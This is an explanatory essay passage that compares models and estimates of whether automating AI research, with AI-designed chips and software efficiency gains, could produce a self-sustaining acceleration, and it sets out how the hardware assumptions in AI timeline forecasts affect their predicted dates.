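A hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by less than a tenth if AI can do only half the tasks, because the tasks left to humans limit progress. When AI can do 99% of the tasks but there is little AI labour, making AI more capable adds almost nothing, since the same computing power has to cover all the work. Tadepalli proves that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and that neither can replace the other. The return to research must be above 1 for each.

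Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and by an outside estimate, software accounts for 46% of this growth. On METR's own set of tasks, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the remaining work that only humans could do before. These figures give a return on capability of 3.45.

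Both returns are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in another 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. The rate of efficiency progress also affected the outcome most. Acceleration happened in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

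The estimate of capability rests on the weaker assumptions. One is that a task's length measures its difficulty. Another is that the pattern among METR's 96 tasks also holds for research projects much longer than any of them. If AI still can't do a few kinds of work for reasons other than length, such as judging which questions are worth asking, the return could be much lower.

Tadepalli holds the number and quality of chips fixed, arguing that they change too slowly to contribute to a rapid software acceleration. In the model, though, faster chips would increase the supply of AI labour, just as more efficient software does. They would help if efficiency is the bottleneck but add little if capability is. AI-designed chips are therefore most valuable when AI can already do nearly all research tasks but there isn't enough computing power to run it on all of them.

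### Forethought's estimates for three loops

The estimates above cover software research and chip design. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also considers chip production. It examines whether each feedback loop would keep accelerating once AI, and robots where necessary, did all the work. In a companion essay, Forethought estimates how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits.

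| Loop | Return to research | Chance that this loop accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2 | 50% | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | About 4, less if limits are near | 65% | 75% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% | 10⁵-fold |

Forethought's estimate for software starts from measured gains in efficiency. The return was about 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought then adjusts the estimate upwards, because research makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and downwards, because computing power is limited. The final estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

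Forethought starts its estimate for chip technology from a return of about 5, the same figure that a β of 0.2 implies. It assumes thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to hardware research and physical experiments for the rest, which lowers the return to 3. This is like capping the automated share of hardware research at 60% in Davidson and colleagues' condition. Forethought then doubles the return to 6, because a company with better chips can train more capable models as well as run more of them. It cuts this to 4 because the easiest improvements come first, then reduces it further, by an unspecified amount, because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits.

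The doubling is the weakest step in this argument, since no measurement supports its size. But the conclusion holds without it, because the same cut of a third would leave a return of 2, still above 1.

The argument is simpler for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output at least doubles when inputs double. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles. Raw materials could become harder to extract, but in the past new technology has more than made up for that.

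When several loops run together, Forethought adds up their returns, as in the explosion condition for full automation, so the chance of acceleration rises with each added loop. It rises less than it would if the loops were independent, because some problems would weaken several loops at once. For example, both chip loops would weaken if more computing power stopped making AI smarter.

The estimates of the limits are even rougher. Forethought assumes that training the first AI as capable as a top human expert will take about 10²⁹ FLOP, and that a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore cut training compute by a factor of 10⁵, and Forethought guesses that a further factor of 10⁷ may be possible. Chips could improve about 100-fold with current technology and perhaps a million-fold before they reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics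 requires to erase a bit. The figure for chip production is based on energy captured on Earth.

At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, chips would reach the 100-fold improvement in under 12 years and the million-fold improvement in about 35. If AI made chip research several times faster, current technology could reach its limit in only a few years. Further growth would then need a new kind of chip, which would take a long time to develop.

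In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a short software explosion fades after about a thousandfold gain, and slower growth follows as AI works on chip technology and production. AI-assisted chip design would then mainly affect progress after the easy software gains run out.

Forethought qualifies its odds with "very roughly" and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation. The odds also provide little independent support for the explosion condition, because Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote the 2026 paper, and Forethought's analysis and the paper rely on much of the same data.

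### How strong the feedback is now

The thresholds describe what would happen at a given level of automation, and other researchers have tried to measure how strong the software loop already is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, represent the loop as a chain of effects and multiply their strengths:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

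They set the first factor at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. A 1% rise in software efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. The loop is self-sustaining if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%, since 0.065 × 15% is about 1%.

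The actual increase seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from seeing little clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower still. They also expect the effect of each point to grow, because recent models have sped up research far more than early ones did.

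A gain of 9% per point puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6, below the required 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave hardware research for future work, but we can use the explosion condition to estimate roughly what it could add. With a weight of 5, automating 8% of chip research would contribute the missing 0.4. This estimate combines two rough calibrations and ignores the delay in making chips, but it shows how modest help from chip research could make a software loop self-sustaining when it is too weak alone.

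*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic estimate. Its 22 authors include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the return to software research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. If AI automated all the research, the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

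The two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work, and Chan and colleagues describe what would follow if people did none of it. They also list frictions that could invalidate the calculation: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as long training runs.

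### Short spurts and software that needs more chips

Even a self-sustaining loop may stop quickly. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt and describe two causes. AI may speed up only one part of the work, so the other part soon accounts for most of the cost. Or the part AI improves may have little room for improvement, as kernels do.

A METR experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gives some evidence of such a ceiling. METR had AI agents look for ways to train a small language model faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding gains, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

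A different limit applies if new software works only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is software quality and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing until the developer gets more computing power. If T then doubles to 200, and A is at least that high, capability rises fourfold to 40,000. Automated software research would improve AI quickly up to the limit set by existing chips, and from then on the supply of better or additional chips would determine the pace.

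The real relationship is probably weaker. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs mainly because they expected to have ever more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers with little computing power already do to some extent.

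## What forecasts of AI timing assume about hardware

Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach a given capability has to assume something about chips. Some forecasters hold computing power fixed, and others extend its past growth. A few assume that chips improve as research spending rises, or that AI speeds up chip research.

Tom Davidson's model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, lets AI automate chip research. Davidson and Daniel Eth leave out hardware progress in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which examines what better software could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. In *GATE*, chip progress depends on spending.

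In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Their forecast of the takeoff, the period of rapid progress after AI automates coding, held computing power fixed. In their newer model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power follows a projected path. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that computing power keeps growing at its current rate.

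| Forecast | What determines computing power | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Spending, and chip research that AI partly automates | AI that can do almost everything in 2040, or by the early 2030s with newer data |
| *GATE* | Spending on chips and on chip research | The same milestone in 2034, with median settings |
| Eth and Davidson | Fixed | No date; much more capable AI possible within months of automating AI research |
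| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Fixed | Each doubling of AI's boost to research takes about 0.7 times as long as the last |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | A projected path | Superhuman coder in December 2031, with median settings |
| METR | Current growth continues | Over 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 |

The models differ in many other ways, so the gaps between their forecast dates don't measure the effect of the hardware assumption. Changing that assumption within a single model gives better evidence.

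### Chips that respond to AI or to money

Davidson's model divides software and hardware research into many tasks. It estimates the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of them, and the amount needed for AI that can do all of them. As training runs grow from the first amount to the second, AI takes over more of the work in both fields, and progress speeds up.

The model's forecast date moved about a decade earlier because computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected. The date is therefore sensitive to current growth rates, but the revision doesn't show how much AI-assisted chip research contributed.

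In *GATE*, hardware efficiency H, measured in FLOP per year per dollar, follows this equation:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × room left

The constant θ sets the pace, φ determines how much harder research gets as chips improve, and λ is the return to extra spending. "Room left" is the share of possible improvement that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale, and it falls from 1 to 0 as chips approach a physical limit. If chips can improve 1,000-fold in total, progress runs at half its unrestricted rate once they are about 32 times better than at the start.

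The equation measures research input in dollars and does not separate human from AI labour. In this equation, AI speeds up chip research only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money for research. If AI also let the same research budget produce better chips, a user would have to raise θ or λ to represent this.

Epoch AI reports that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, *GATE* projects enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But this result depends partly on enormous budgets, since by default the model immediately devotes about 20% of world output to AI. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) consider the model's default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and put its optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Spending on this scale can make up for slow chip progress, so the model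 may understate the importance of better chips when budgets are realistic.

*GATE* also limits how quickly software can improve. Potlogea and Ho explain that software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, for example by more than 1,000% a year.

### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to find out whether software progress alone could sustain an acceleration. They estimate that the computing power needed to train or run AI of a given capability halves about every six months. Software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which implies that AI researchers could improve software quickly enough to overcome diminishing returns.

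They acknowledge that hardware would not stay constant and that its growth would make an explosion more likely, so fixed hardware is a cautious assumption for their question. They also name two obstacles, limited compute for experiments and long training runs, and argue that more efficient software could ease both.

Adding chips might matter little during such a burst. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites Davidson's estimate that automating AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one. In the article's example, software lets each chip run three times as many AI workers every year, so three years of progress turn 10 million workers into 270 million. Doubling the number of chips, which currently takes about a year, would raise that only to 540 million.

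The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast was similarly optimistic about software. If the first doubling of AI's boost to research took six months and each later doubling took 0.7 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months, though in practice progress would reach some limit first.

The newer model predicts less progress from software alone. It focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With median settings, if only taste improved after full automation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings would get faster in 38% of simulations. In some of the others, the acceleration fades until more computing power arrives, and in those cases better chips could make a large difference.

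### How far dates move in the AI Futures Model

The authors' earlier model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, almost five years before the newer one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the difference:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
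| Software progress also depends on compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly about the growth of coding ability | 1 year |

About two of the five years of delay therefore involve computing power, although slower hiring accounts for part of one of them. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production, so assumptions about AI-designed chips add nothing to the delay.

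The forecasters instead adjust for this omission by hand. In December 2025 Eli Lifland raised his probability that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years from 43% to 60%. His two main reasons were that AI would speed up chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and that researchers could shift to work that needs less compute. Hardware therefore accounts for only part of the 17-point increase.

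*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) still left automated hardware research out of its model. Brendan Halstead wrote that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. He counts a takeoff as complete when AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To adjust for this omission, he gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A takeoff that would otherwise last 20 years is therefore equally likely to last 2, 5, 10 or 20 years. This rule halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years.

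Both adjustments are judgements rather than results of a hardware model. They shorten the period after AI automates coding but don't change when that automation happens. They shorten it most where software progress would otherwise be slow.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November 2026 that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group changed their forecasts because of new evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research, not because of anything to do with chips. If the new forecast is right, such an AI will arrive before any chip whose design starts now, since even a chip developed as quickly as Jalapeño would not reach data centres until late 2028.

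### How slower compute growth delays capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make software progress depend on computing power. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a given success rate. In their model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, and software efficiency A improves through experiments:

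growth rate of A = k × A^(−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, k is a constant, β again measures diminishing returns and λ is the return to more experiments. As with research effort and Moore's law, steady progress requires E^λ to grow as fast as A^β, so in the long run software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate:

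growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%, estimated at about 0.45. Since the growth rate of compute is multiplied only by constants, halving it also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same software, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, time horizon followed close to a straight line, with similar slopes for both families. But the line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are limited evidence.

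One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The table shows how much later AI reaches each milestone than it would if compute kept growing at its past rate.

| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay |
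|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 2 years |
| 1 month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| 1 month | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delay for the one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

The forecast's dates now look too late because it extends a seven-month doubling trend, but the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Compute growth and horizon growth could still be linked at the faster pace.

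The assumption that software progress depends only on experiment compute matters more. Whitfill and colleagues call it contestable and note that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. In an appendix they add human researchers as an input, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They don't test what would happen if AI suddenly multiplied the research workforce. METR, which introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expects slower compute growth to have a milder effect because more investment in algorithms would partly make up for it.

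The equation also implies that faster compute growth would speed up capabilities. Suppose chip price-performance grew 2.2× a year instead of 1.49×, doubling its logarithmic growth rate, while spending stayed on its previous path. The next table compares the equation's prediction with a case in which software improves 3× a year regardless of compute.

| Compute growth per year before the change | Faster horizon growth if software depends on compute | Faster horizon growth if software improves 3× regardless |
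|---|---|---|
| 5× | 25% | 15% |
| 3× | 36% | 18% |
| 2× | 58% | 22% |

Better chips matter much more if software progress depends on compute, because they then speed up software progress too. They also matter more when spending grows slowly, as OpenAI projected for the end of the decade. The percentages describe the eventual growth rates. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time needed to turn new computing power into trained models, and improved chip designs take even longer to reach data centres.

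### Expert estimates of AI's effect on research

Most questions in surveys of AI researchers are about AI progress in general. 80,000 Hours reports that experts gave a 40–60% chance that the intelligence-explosion argument is broadly correct, and a 10% chance that AI would become vastly more capable than humans within two years of the first human-level system. Neither estimate separates the effect of software progress from that of better chips.

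Forecasts of AI timing can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people was 2047 when the question was about every task, but 2116 when it was about every occupation.

More recent estimates address the speed of AI research directly. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

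Estimates of the benefit to individual workers vary more. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 in which the average answer was a fourfold gain. It also cites a METR study that measured gains of 4–20% in coding speed. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold gain for coding.

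None of these surveys or estimates covers chip design. The closest evidence is from interviews that Forethought reports, in which experts estimated that a fast AI chip designer could make hardware progress two to four times as fast. If AI found a perfect graphics processor design within two years, progress over that period would be 4 to 14 times as fast. Forethought's note doesn't give the number of interviewees or the exact questions.

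### Would new chips arrive too late to matter?

Eth, Davidson and the AI Futures forecasters think software progress could transform AI before hardware has time to change. Chan and colleagues also focus on software in the near term, because its feedback loop is much shorter. On this view, AI-designed chips would mostly arrive after AI had automated AI research.

Others expect computing power to determine how fast AI advances. Whitfill and colleagues assume this in their forecast as a plausible simplification, and *GATE* ties rapid AI progress to growth in chips and the economy. 80,000 Hours describes a group, mostly economists, that expects change to accelerate over 5 to 20 years, driven mainly by chips and robots. It considers the evidence for feedback through hardware stronger than that for feedback through algorithms, partly because AI companies' revenue has grown 4–5× a year while their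 computing power has grown 3–4×, so each expansion of computing power has helped to pay for the next.

The software view would look weaker if companies greatly increased their AI research workforce but software efficiency improved no faster, or if useful experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues consider the existing evidence mixed. They propose that companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

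If spending growth slows around 2028, as OpenAI projected, the compute view implies that growth in time horizons should slow in roughly the same proportion. If time horizons kept growing at the old rate or accelerated, computing power could not be the main limit. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already some evidence against a strict version of this view, which would require compute growth to have doubled as well. But the estimate covers one company over a short period, and extra AI researchers might help less once they have used up the compute available for experiments.
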